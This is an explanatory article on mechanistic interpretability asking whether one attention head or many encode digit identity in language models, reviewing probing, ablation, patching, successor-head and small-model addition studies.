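# Is There a Single Attention Head for Digits? One Component versus Many in Language Models

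## What it would mean for one attention head to encode a digit

An attention head is a small unit of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It copies information from earlier points in a text to the current one. Even a small model such as Google's Gemma 2 2B has about two hundred heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what the parts of a network compute, have found some heads with a recognisable function.

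Encoding digits seems like another job that a single attention head could do. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that two language models represent each digit of a number as a point on a circle with ten positions. Some part of the model has to produce that representation and move it to where a calculation uses it. A *digit head* would be a single attention head whose job is to encode digit identity, meaning which value from 0 to 9 a digit has at a given place in a number. Alternatively, many heads, perhaps in several layers, might do this together.

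Whether one component or many encode a digit depends a good deal on what "encode" means, and the word is imprecise. The sum 47 + 38 = 85 illustrates this.

### How a number enters the model

A language model processes text as tokens rather than characters. A tokeniser first splits the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model then looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one.

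Tokenisers differ in how they split numbers. Meta's Llama 3 has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "47+38=" becomes four tokens: 47, +, 38, =. Google's Gemma models split numbers into single digits, so the same prompt becomes six tokens: 4, 7, +, 3, 8, =. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the newest generation still does this. Both designs are common. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models also use single digits, while the latest open GPT models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits.

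Under Llama 3's scheme, nothing about the token for 47 connects it to a 4 and a 7. Vocabulary entries are arbitrary. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) lists 9 as entry 24 and 10 as entry 605. Any information Llama 3 has about the digits inside 47 was learned in training. Gemma's tokens identify each digit but not its place. When Gemma processes the 4, it has no access to the 7 that follows, so it cannot determine at that position whether the 4 counts units, tens or hundreds. Tokenisers with three-digit tokens have the same problem above 999. GPT-style ones split long numbers from the left, so 1347 becomes 134 and 7, with the tens digit at the end of the first token. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas forced the split to run from the right.

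As Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic*, the two schemes also require different outputs. Llama 3 has to produce 85 in one step, while Gemma has to produce only the 8 and can leave the 5 to the next step. Spaces matter a little too. In the three-number sums that Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 in *All for One*, the prompt ended in a space with its own token, so the answer had to form at the space, not at the equals sign.

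### What a head can write

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the description of transformers that most of this research uses. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads to this vector, then the output of an MLP, a non-linear sublayer that works on one position at a time. Later layers take the accumulated sum as input.

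The output of head $h$ at position $i$ is

$$o^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The matrices $W^h_V$ and $W^h_O$ are learned in training and then fixed. The shares come from applying a softmax to the scores $x_i^\top (W^h_Q)^\top W^h_K\, x_j$, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1 for each $i$. So a head has two separable parts. The QK circuit, $(W^h_Q)^\top W^h_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W^h_O W^h_V$, determines what it writes when it attends there.

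A head's output is a weighted average of earlier vectors after one linear transformation, which is fairly restrictive. For example, a first-layer head in a Gemma model that attends equally to both digits writes exactly the same vector for 47 and 74. Its inputs are token embeddings with no position information, and Gemma's position encoding affects where heads attend but not what they copy. To distinguish the two numbers, the model would need a head that attends unequally to the digits, a head in a later layer whose inputs already mark each digit's place, or separate heads for tens and units.

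The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add, so the residual stream after the attention step is $x_i + \sum_h o^h_i$. This sum can identify a digit perfectly even when no single term does, which is why it matters whether one head encodes the digit or several do together. One head has enough room to encode all ten digits, because it typically writes through 64 or 128 dimensions and ten distinct points never need more than nine.

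The formula ignores normalisation, and recent models depart from it slightly further. Gemma 4 also normalises after each sublayer, so the size of one head's contribution depends on the other heads' outputs in that layer. In most sizes of the model, the layers that attend over the whole text also reuse keys as values, so each head's QK and OV circuits there are no longer independent. The heads' contributions still add up, but both changes make it harder to study one head in isolation.

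### Three things that "encoding a digit" can mean

In the weakest sense, encoding a digit means that its identity is present at the digit's own token, which doesn't require an attention head. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained simple classifiers on number embeddings alone, before any attention, and could almost perfectly read a number's remainder on division by 10, which is its units digit, in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This seems to be normal for transformers but isn't automatic, since accuracy stayed at chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, that they trained on the same text. The information also persists across layers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, could read number values at most layers of six models, usually with more than 90% accuracy, and they attribute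 most of this consistency to the residual stream.

This makes one kind of false positive very easy to get, because any head that attends to its own position and does not suppress the relevant directions will carry the digit from its input to its output. The new information a head could add at this position is the digit's place, which in Gemma means the fact that the 7 in 47 comes after a 4.

To produce 85, the model needs information about 47 and 38 at the last position of the prompt, and only attention can move information between positions. Baeumel and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the two numbers arrive through the attention sublayers of layers 15 and 16, out of 32. In Gemma 2 9B, this happens around layer 28. Mamidanna and colleagues identified the same two layers in Llama 3 8B by blocking the exchange of sum-specific information between tokens everywhere else. The model still correctly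 answered 99.5% of the three-number additions it had originally got right. If a digit head exists in the sense that matters most, these two layers are where to look for it. But each has 32 heads, so the search is narrowed only to 64 candidates, and these results don't show whether a single head moves the digits.

The model has to compute the 8 in 47 + 38 = 85, since neither 47 nor 38 has an 8 in the tens place. It comes from 4 + 3 plus the carry from 7 + 8. With its attention shares held fixed, a head can only add a term from 47 to a term from 38, but the carry depends on the 7 and the 8 jointly. This suggests but doesn't prove that MLPs do the computing, because attention shares that vary with the digits could in principle supply the missing interaction. The timing in one experiment is consistent with MLPs computing the digit. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo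 and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. At layer 5 they could read the digits of both operands with accuracies between 88% and 100%, but they could read the first digit of the answer with about 92% accuracy only in the last four or five layers.

In the running example, the digit 8 occurs twice, as the units digit of 38 and as the tens digit of 85, so a researcher who finds "an 8" at the equals sign does not know which one it is. Other sums can separate the two. In 47 + 35 = 82, the 8 appears in the answer but not in the operands, and in 47 + 48 = 95 the reverse is true. A researcher who skips this step can easily credit a head with computing a digit that it only copied.

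### What would count as a digit head

Researchers in this field mostly use three tools. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a model's activations, the vectors inside it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Ablation sets a component's output to zero, or replaces it with an average over many prompts, to see what breaks. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, to test what it causes. For example, Baeumel and colleagues patched a group of MLP neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578. A successful patch would change the answer to 573, the old answer with the new units digit. Across their test pairs for addition in Llama 3 8B, such patches on the units digit succeeded about half of the time.

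Suppose someone claims that one attention head in Llama 3 moves the units digit of the first number to the equals sign. The head's output there should then differ for each of the ten possible digits, and removing the head should remove information about the digit from that position. The head should do this without other heads and have little other function. Patching its output from 47 + 38 into 42 + 38 should also change the answer from 80 to 85, because both sums carry a 1 and so only the units digit should change.

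The rival claim is that many heads are involved. Each might carry a full copy of the digit or only part of it, and these two versions lead to quite different predictions.

| Test | One digit head | Several full copies | Several parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe one head's output | All ten digits distinct | All ten distinct, in more than one head | Some digits run together; only the sum separates all ten |
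| Remove one head | Digit lost | Little change | Partial loss, with particular digits confused |
| Keep one head, strip digit information from the rest | Digit survives | Digit survives | Digit does not survive |
| Remove the head on tasks without numbers | Little damage | No firm prediction | Damage likely if heads share several jobs, but not required |
| Patch one head's output | Digit moves | Digit may move | Moves between some pairs of digits and not others |

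Suppose two heads each encode part of a digit. One writes whether the digit is odd or even, and the other writes its remainder on division by 5. Together these identify all ten digits, but neither is enough alone. Without the odd-even head, the model would confuse 7 with 2, since both leave remainder 2. Patching only that head from 47 + 38 into 42 + 38 could therefore change the answer from 80 to 85, as if the head encoded the whole digit. Patching it from 44 + 38 instead would show that it doesn't, because 4 and 2 are both even and the answer would stay at 80. One successful patch is therefore weak evidence that a single head encodes the digit, and the test has to cover many pairs of digits.

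Something like this happens in a real model for a count rather than a digit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a language model keeps track of the number of characters in the current line. The outputs of five important heads in the first layer sum to a vector that tracks the count. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens before its attention starts to spread out, and that number differs from head to head.

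Full copies are mainly a problem for ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching any one of several redundant carriers can flip a decision even though removing any one of them does not. In its worked case, the original answer leads by 1 and each removal reduces that lead by only ½. Real networks also show self-repair, in which later components adjust after an ablation and partly restore the behaviour. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can then understate a component's importance. A digit head with a backup could therefore look dispensable, so finding no damage after removing one head does not refute the idea of a digit head.

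A test of whether one head is enough should replace the other heads' outputs with averages over prompts with different numbers. This erases the particular digits but keeps the heads' general contribution. Deleting the heads would remove that contribution too, and the model would get the sum wrong for reasons unrelated to digits. Mamidanna and colleagues used averages of this kind on whole layers, and found that cruder methods, such as forcing each token to attend only to itself, broke the model when they applied them over many layers.

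The requirement that the head do little else may be the hardest to meet. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the heads and MLPs behind six tasks, including addition, in five models. With one selection method, removing a task's own set of components reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' sets did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the few heads that the tasks shared had general-purpose roles. The sets contained many MLPs, and Li and Subramani were not looking for digit heads, so a specialised head could still exist. But showing that removing a head damages addition is not enough to identify one. Removing it must also leave tasks without numbers mostly intact and hurt digit tasks more than removing other heads at random does.

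## Reading digits from activations with probes

Researchers usually try probing first because it needs only recorded activations and a small classifier. They have learned a good deal from it about how language models represent digits, but much less about which component produces those representations.

### The circular probe

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2000, one at a time, and recorded the residual stream at each number's last token. They then fitted a circular probe for every layer and every place in the number. A circular probe is a matrix $P$ with two rows, so it maps an activation $h$ to a point in the plane. Training chooses $P$ to minimise

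$$\sum \left\| P h - \big(\cos(2\pi d/10),\ \sin(2\pi d/10)\big) \right\|^2$$

over the training numbers, where $d$ is the digit at the chosen place. The ten digits therefore have ten targets on a circle, 36° apart.

For the tens digit of 375, $d$ is 7, so the target angle is 252° and the target point is (−0.31, −0.95). Suppose the trained probe maps the activation for 375 to (−0.40, −0.80). The angle of that point is about 243°, and 243/36 is about 6.8, which rounds to 7. Any angle between 234° and 270° gives the same reading, regardless of the point's distance from the centre.

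Levy and Geva fitted such probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. They repeated this in other bases, dividing the circle into as many parts as the base has digits. The table gives the share of numbers for which the probes got every digit right, averaged from layer 3 onwards.

| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 2 and 4 | 16% | 13% |
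| Other bases from 3 to 14 | 5–8% | 2–12% |
| 1000 | 0% | 1% |
| 2000 | 0% | 0% |

Base 10 clearly scores highest. Base 5 probably does well because 5, 25 and 125 divide 10, 100 and 1000, so the last three decimal digits of a number determine its last three digits in base 5. The models can have some information about the other bases and still score low, because one wrong digit counts as a failure and a number near 2000 has seven digits in base 3. Fu and colleagues could read a number's remainder on division by 3, which is its last digit in base 3, almost perfectly from the embeddings of Llama 3 8B.

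The Mistral result also depends on attention, because Mistral has one token per digit. A probe that reads the 3 and the 7 of 375 at the final 5 is reading information that attention has moved there. Llama has a single token for 375, so attention doesn't need to move information between the digits.

High accuracy does not prove that the digits lie on a circle, though. Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the average activations for the ten digits can be linearly independent. If they are, a linear map can send them to any ten points in the plane, including points on a circle with the digits in scrambled order. Plots that don't impose a circle are better evidence of the shape. Levy and Geva averaged Llama's layer-5 activations over all numbers with the same tens digit, then plotted the ten averages along their two main directions of variation. They saw a circular pattern, an example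 of a digit manifold.

Llama's mistakes also suggest that it handles digits separately. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most errors were multiples of 10 or 100, so 833 might become 823 or 633 rather than 834. Levy and Geva had Llama pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If Llama compared overall sizes, it should have done best on the hundreds, but it did worst on them.

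To test whether Llama uses the circular code, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and edited the number's activation at layer 3. They reversed the activation's component along the two probe directions, which moves a digit to the opposite side of the circle, so 7 should become 2 and the answer 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the results were close, for example with the edited digit off by one. A comparable edit based on a linear code for the number's size succeeded less than 1% of the time. So the circle has some causal role, but these edits change digits far less reliably than the probes read them.

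Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have secondary representations, or that some information leaves the number's position before layer 3. One such representation could be a separate feature for parity. Adding 5 to a units digit always changes its parity, but an edit to the circle would not change that feature. If the original digit were 7, the edited circle would point to 2 while the parity feature still indicated an odd digit, so the model might output 1 or 3, the nearest odd digits. This is speculative, but it would explain some of the near misses.

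### Reading whole numbers

Circles with different periods can together identify a whole number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues built a probe on this idea in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025). The probe compresses a number's embedding to 100 dimensions, does the same to a list of sine and cosine values for each integer from 0 to 999, and picks the integer that matches best. Because the same waves describe every integer, the probe can identify numbers that were not in its training data.

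This test is harder than Levy and Geva's, where all ten digits occur in training, and it largely resolves the objection about arbitrary linear maps. Accuracy was close to perfect for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models that Kadlčík and colleagues tried, but it fell to zero when they shuffled which embedding belonged to which number.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its number embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the probe did badly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A failed probe therefore shows only that the information is not in the form the probe assumes, and it may still be present in another form.

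Kadlčík and colleagues also found that their probe misread four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999) in the 1B version of Llama 3. They adjusted the embeddings of those numbers until the probe read them correctly, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the model relies on the wave pattern when it adds.

In follow-up work by much the same team, Štefánik and colleagues compared the embeddings of eight models and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer mostly worked on the others, except for the first and last. So the code at a number's own token persists in much the same form across most layers.

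Štefánik and colleagues also tested numbers that span several tokens. From the last token, they could read the previous token's value with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. The tuned lens, a general-purpose tool for decoding activations, missed much of this information. Attention must have carried the earlier values forward, but the probe does not show how many heads took part.

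### Digits that the model computes

Probes can track where in a model a digit of the answer appears. Sun and colleagues plotted the activations of Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of three-digit additions, coloured by the first digit of the correct answer. The digits were mixed together at layer 15 but formed clusters arranged roughly in a ring at layer 25. At that layer, a circular probe did about as well as a logistic regression and a small neural network, although it uses only two directions. A linear regression on the digit's value failed at every layer.

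The probes recovered the correct digit with more than 90% accuracy, even though the model itself got about half of the selected problems wrong. The probes might have been doing the addition themselves, but Sun and colleagues reply that a probe that could add should already succeed at layer 5, where the operands' digits are readable, and theirs did not. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the operands could be in a form that is easier for a probe to add in later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes probably sharpen partial and noisy information about the result.

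Which digits of the answer are present in the activations also depends on what the model has to output next. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition, with numbers written units first. In models that output one digit at a time, linear probes at the equals sign could read only the units digit of the answer, and accuracy on the other two digits stayed near chance at every layer. In models that output the whole answer as one token, probes could read all three digits by the last layer. How the inputs were split into tokens made little difference. In a model that outputs one digit at a time, a search for the head that supplies the tens digit at the equals sign could find nothing because the model has not yet computed that digit.

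The answer that a probe reads from the activations also affects the model's output. Štefánik and colleagues pushed upper-layer activations towards the pattern that their probe associates with the correct result. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, depending on the model and layer.

### Why different models share the code

Fu and colleagues found Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, including ones that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings. A spike is an unusually strong wave at some period when the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on are treated as a signal. Counts of how often each number occurs in text have the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

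A spike doesn't guarantee a usable digit code, however. Fu and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional embedding:

$$e(n) = A \cdot (n \bmod 10) + B \cdot \lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie at 35, 35.03 and 35.06. Every number below 1000 that ends in 7 lies between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear classifier can separate the units digits. With $B = 31$, the same three numbers lie at 35, 66 and 97, while 10 and 11 lie at 31 and 36, on either side of 7. The classes are thoroughly mixed, so a linear classifier does little better than guessing. The strength of the wave at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on $A$.

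The LSTM that stayed at chance is a real example of this. It had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on the same text, but the transformer scored 85 for the units digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, numbers with the same units digit were so spread out that the groups for different digits overlapped. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

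The transformer's score also depends on the training text. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers in each passage for numbers from elsewhere, the score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with an independent random draw, it fell to chance. The spikes remained in both cases, so how often each number appears can produce them on its own, but the usable code also depends on the contexts in which each number appears.

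Models can also learn the code from arithmetic, but only under some conditions. When a model was trained on additions of up to nine digits, with numbers split into three-digit tokens, a circular probe on its embeddings reached 84% accuracy. Each output token in this task is a sum modulo 1000, which makes periodic features useful. When the sums were small enough to fit in one token, the probe reached only 11%, where chance is 10%, because the model can treat the tokens as arbitrary labels. The periods also depend on the number base. Training in base 15 produced usable features with periods 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the bases' prime factors. 10 and 15 are each a product of two different primes, which lets the task split into two smaller ones, but 16 is not.

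The released models whose embeddings gave near-perfect readings of the units digit include two Mamba models, which pass information along the text by recurrence instead of attention. So models can learn the code without attention heads.

### Magnitude and digit identity

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the activations of 26 numbers between 1 and 1000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Differences in the logarithms of the numbers accounted for 55–63% of the variance in these distances, and digit count for only 8–15%. Digit count is how many digits a number has, not which digits they are, so these results don't contradict the findings above or show that the circular code is a minor detail.

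Cacioli uses the term elsewhere for how many digits a number has, which changes between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, so it almost certainly doesn't mean digit identity here. The 8–15% therefore doesn't estimate how much of the representation concerns digit identity.

The choice of numbers would also have hidden a code for the units digit, because 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in 0. Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure only if the magnitude models fitted poorly, which never happened.

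More generally, a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide to how well a probe can read it. Suppose that size contributes 9 units of variance and that the units digit lies on a separate circle of radius 1, which contributes 1 unit, or 10% of the total. Neighbouring digits are still 0.62 apart, so with noise of around 0.05 in each direction, a probe would read essentially every digit correctly. The two findings are compatible if size accounts for most of the variance and digits occupy a few directions of their own. The helix that other researchers found in GPT-J, an older open model, has both a linear part and periodic parts.

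### From decoding to a digit head

The circular probe is linear, so its reading of the residual stream is a sum of contributions:

$$P x = P e + \sum_h P\, o^h + \sum_m P\, u^m$$

Here $e$ is the token's embedding, and $o^h$ and $u^m$ are the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs at that position. The probe receives only their sum. For the digit 7, one head could write the whole point (−0.31, −0.95), or one head could write (−0.31, 0) and another (0, −0.95). The first of these two heads would write the same output for a 3, and the second would write the same output for an 8, so neither identifies the digit alone. The probe reads 7 in both cases, and it would also read 7 if the embedding supplied the whole point and no head contributed.

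A researcher can compute each component's term in this sum, but the terms depend on the choice of $P$. If the stream contains two copies of the digit in different directions, a probe that reads only one copy is as accurate as one that reads both, but the first probe attributes nothing to the head that wrote the other copy. Comparing layers helps only a little, because a rise in accuracy from one layer to the next narrows the search to dozens of heads and an MLP, and it may mean only that the digit changed into a form the probe can read.

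Probing one head's output directly avoids this problem, but a probe can succeed there even if the head has no special role in handling digits. A head that attends to the token 7 passes on a compressed version of the token's vector, even if its OV circuit has nothing to do with digits. Even a random compression of this kind will usually keep ten well-separated clusters apart, so a probe could still read the digit. The probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with its accuracy on the same head with random weights, rather than with the 10% that guessing would give.

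Even a head that clearly beats this baseline may write information that later components don't use. Studies of magnitude show that the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses can be large. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear classifier on the activations at the end of the prompt was right for 93–99% of pairs, while the models' own answers were right for 50–70%. The prompt contained only one worked example, which explains some of the gap, since the models' accuracy improved with more examples.

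Cacioli found a similar mismatch between layers by pushing activations along a direction for magnitude. At layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, this changed the model's comparisons about four times as much as pushing in random directions. At layer 23, where the magnitude structure was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the direction came from a probe fitted to 26 points in 4,096 dimensions. Later layers may also use magnitude in a way that this edit doesn't capture.

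The edits by Levy and Geva and by Kadlčík and colleagues are better evidence that models use the digit code, because they changed the models' answers. But they altered the embedding or the whole residual stream at the number's position. Every later head that attends there receives the altered version, so the results would look the same whether one head or thirty carried the digit onwards.

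## Single heads that come closest: successor heads and heads in small trained models

One way around this problem is to take a single head and calculate from its weights what it would output for each digit. The best-known result is the successor head, which turns a number into the next one. Small transformers trained only to add or to count are also a good place to look for a digit head, because they have so few heads that researchers can study every one.

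### Finding successor heads in the weights

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for attention heads that map a member of an ordered sequence to the next member, such as 1 to 2 or Monday to Tuesday. They could search for these heads without running the models on any text. For each head $h$ and token $t$, they computed

$$W_U\, W^h_O W^h_V\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

From right to left, the embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the token $t$ into a vector, the model's first MLP transforms it, and the head's OV circuit acts on the result. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then converts the head's output into a logit, or score, for every possible next token. The calculation leaves out all other components and assumes that the head attends only to $t$.

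A head passes the test for Monday if Tuesday gets a higher logit than the other six days. The head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, over a set that includes the numbers 1 to 200, number words, days, months and letters. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes for more than half. This test is fairly lenient because it only compares tokens within the same sequence, so a head could pass for Monday while giving its highest logit to an unrelated word.

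Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Not every model has one (GPT-2 Large doesn't), but in Pythia 1.4B, a head in layer 12 scores eight times as high as any other head, so the next-best head passes the test for at most one token in eight.

It might seem surprising that a head can compute a new digit at all, since its OV circuit is only a linear map. But incrementing has a single input, and for that a linear map is enough. If the digit $d$ lies on a circle at an angle of $36d$ degrees, the OV circuit only has to rotate it by another 36°:

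$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos 36^\circ & -\sin 36^\circ\\ \sin 36^\circ & \cos 36^\circ\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos (36d)^\circ\\ \sin (36d)^\circ\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos (36(d+1))^\circ\\ \sin (36(d+1))^\circ\end{pmatrix}$$

Even the step from 39 to 40 doesn't require a separate carry. Suppose a units digit of 9 raises the logits of all numbers ending in 0, and a tens digit of 3 raises the logits of 31 to 40. Only 40 is in both groups. So a single head can compute a digit in the easiest case, but this doesn't tell us much about addition, where the carry depends on two digits jointly.

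### Mod-10 features

To find out what information the head in Pythia 1.4B uses, Gould and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the first MLP. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. For each number, the researchers removed these directions one at a time and recorded which removal most reduced the probability of the next number.

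On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given units digit shared the same most important direction. Gould and colleagues averaged these directions over 100 training runs and called the resulting ten vectors, $f_0$ to $f_9$, the *mod-10 features*. When they passed $f_i$ alone through the head, the output favoured numbers whose units digit is one higher than $i$.

Other methods also found the mod-10 pattern, which matters because a share of 58.5% isn't overwhelming and an autoencoder can find patterns that the model doesn't use. Gould and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the units digit of numbers up to 500, and its directions were similar to the mod-10 features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. The probe also gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 tokens outside its training data, such as number words and months. Among the 16 neurons in the first MLP that mattered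 most for incrementing, the most common firing pattern repeated every ten numbers.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a similar result for addition. A search for neurons that track remainders in addition prompts found more than a couple of strong ones only for division by 10.

Gould and colleagues also tried to change the head's output by editing the features. For example, they subtracted a multiple of $f_5$ from the vector for "fifth" and added the same multiple of $f_7$. The head then favoured "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

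Edits towards smaller digits mostly failed. Changing the 5 in 35 to a 3 should make the head favour 34, but it favoured a number in the forties. The head has a general bias towards larger numbers that the mod-10 features lack, so it must also use some other information about size. Steering with these features also failed for days and letters.

The number 10 may be less special in newer models. In Pythia 1.4B, a probe for remainders on division by 7 got every day of the week wrong. But Fu and colleagues found that remainders on division by 7 and 9, which could be read no better than chance in smaller models, became readable in larger or newer ones, with scores of 84 and 92 out of 100 in DeepSeek-V3.

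All of the mod-10 evidence from Pythia concerns the output of the first MLP, many layers before the successor head. The head applies a fixed linear map, which cannot separate two numbers that its input doesn't already separate. So the head reads a code for digit identity that the embedding and the first MLP have already produced, rather than creating it, and writes the next member of the sequence. Removing the head would leave that code in place at the number's own token, where every other component could still read it.

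### The rest of the job

Successor heads also do quite a lot besides incrementing. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia 1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text and recorded where the head's direct contribution to the output improved the model's predictions. Incrementing accounted for about 38% of the improvement, or 33% with a slightly different kind of ablation. Under that second ablation, completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens and predicting some larger member of a sequence each accounted for 10 or 11%. To complete an acronym, for example, the head might attend to "Defense" when the next token is "OSD". The head therefore clearly fails the requirement that a digit head do little else.

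In each of 64 numbered lists taken from real text, the successor head raised the logit of the correct next item more than any other head did. This is strong evidence that the head matters, but the comparison was only with other heads. It doesn't show how much MLPs contribute or whether the model would fail without the head.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found that a successor head can't continue a sequence by itself. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts about people born in February, March and April, and the model had to supply the next month. They also used equivalent prompts with numerals and number words. A head in layer 4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, and a head in layer 7 passes this information to the end of the prompt. The successor head, in layer 9, attends to the most recent member.

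Lan and colleagues first cut the model down to the components each task needed, then removed one component at a time. They measured performance as the gap in logits between the correct answer and the last member of the sequence shown. For numerals, removing the successor head reduced performance by 35%, about the same as removing the layer-4 head (33%) and less than removing the layer-7 head (42%). Removing the MLP in layer 9 reduced it by more than 90%.

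Before that MLP, the model usually didn't yet favour the correct answer. Lan and colleagues therefore think the MLP does most of the incrementing, and the head may only boost the result or act as a backup. This partly conflicts with Gould and colleagues' account, but both could be right, because the MLP comes directly after the head in the same layer and may amplify an answer the head has started to write. Or GPT-2 Small may simply differ from Pythia. Lan and colleagues also found a successor head in Llama 2 7B. Removing it did more damage than removing the GPT-2 Small head for numerals (57%), but less for months (27%, compared with 43%).

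Elhelo and Geva (2024) later extended the search in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, which scored the heads of six language models on 20 relations, again from the weights alone. One relation mapped a year to the following year. Removing the heads that scored highest on it reduced accuracy on that task from 92% to zero, while removing random heads reduced it only to 87%. The effect was very specific, since accuracy on other tasks fell only from 83% to 79%. But Elhelo and Geva removed heads in order of their scores, up to a limit of 150 in most of the models, so the effect belongs to a group of heads and doesn't show that any one of them was essential.

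Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models, each with about a billion active parameters, on sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. The models continued 76% to 81% of the sequences correctly. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that best matched the attention pattern expected of a successor head and replaced their outputs with averages. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

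| Model | Five candidate heads removed | Five random heads from the same layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −21 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −58 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 | −21 |

In OLMoE, removing eight heads that attend to the previous token reduced accuracy by 58 points, so the search for successor heads had missed the important heads in that model. The effects of random removals varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 points in Pythia and OLMoE. Many of the heads were in the first layer, where removing almost anything can break a model.

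Xu's results are weak evidence against successor heads as Gould and colleagues define them, because Xu selected heads by where they attend and never computed the successor score. The top candidate in Pythia 1B gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one, so it was probably a different kind of head. The results are still a good reason not to infer a head's role from its attention pattern. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tests claims about the roles of heads much more rigorously.

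### Addition in a one-layer model

Small models trained on a single task allow a cleaner test because the experimenter chooses the number of heads. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer, three-head transformer to add two five-digit numbers. Each digit is a separate token, and the model writes the answer from left to right.

From the equals sign onwards, each head attends to both numbers' digits in one place, then moves one place to the right at the next step. The heads are one place apart. For example, when the model computes the thousands digit of 54321 + 77779 = 132100, one head attends to the thousands (4 and 7), another to the hundreds (3 and 7) and the last to the tens (2 and 7). The thousands add up to 11, which gives a 1, and the hundreds add up to 10, which carries another 1, so the digit is 2.

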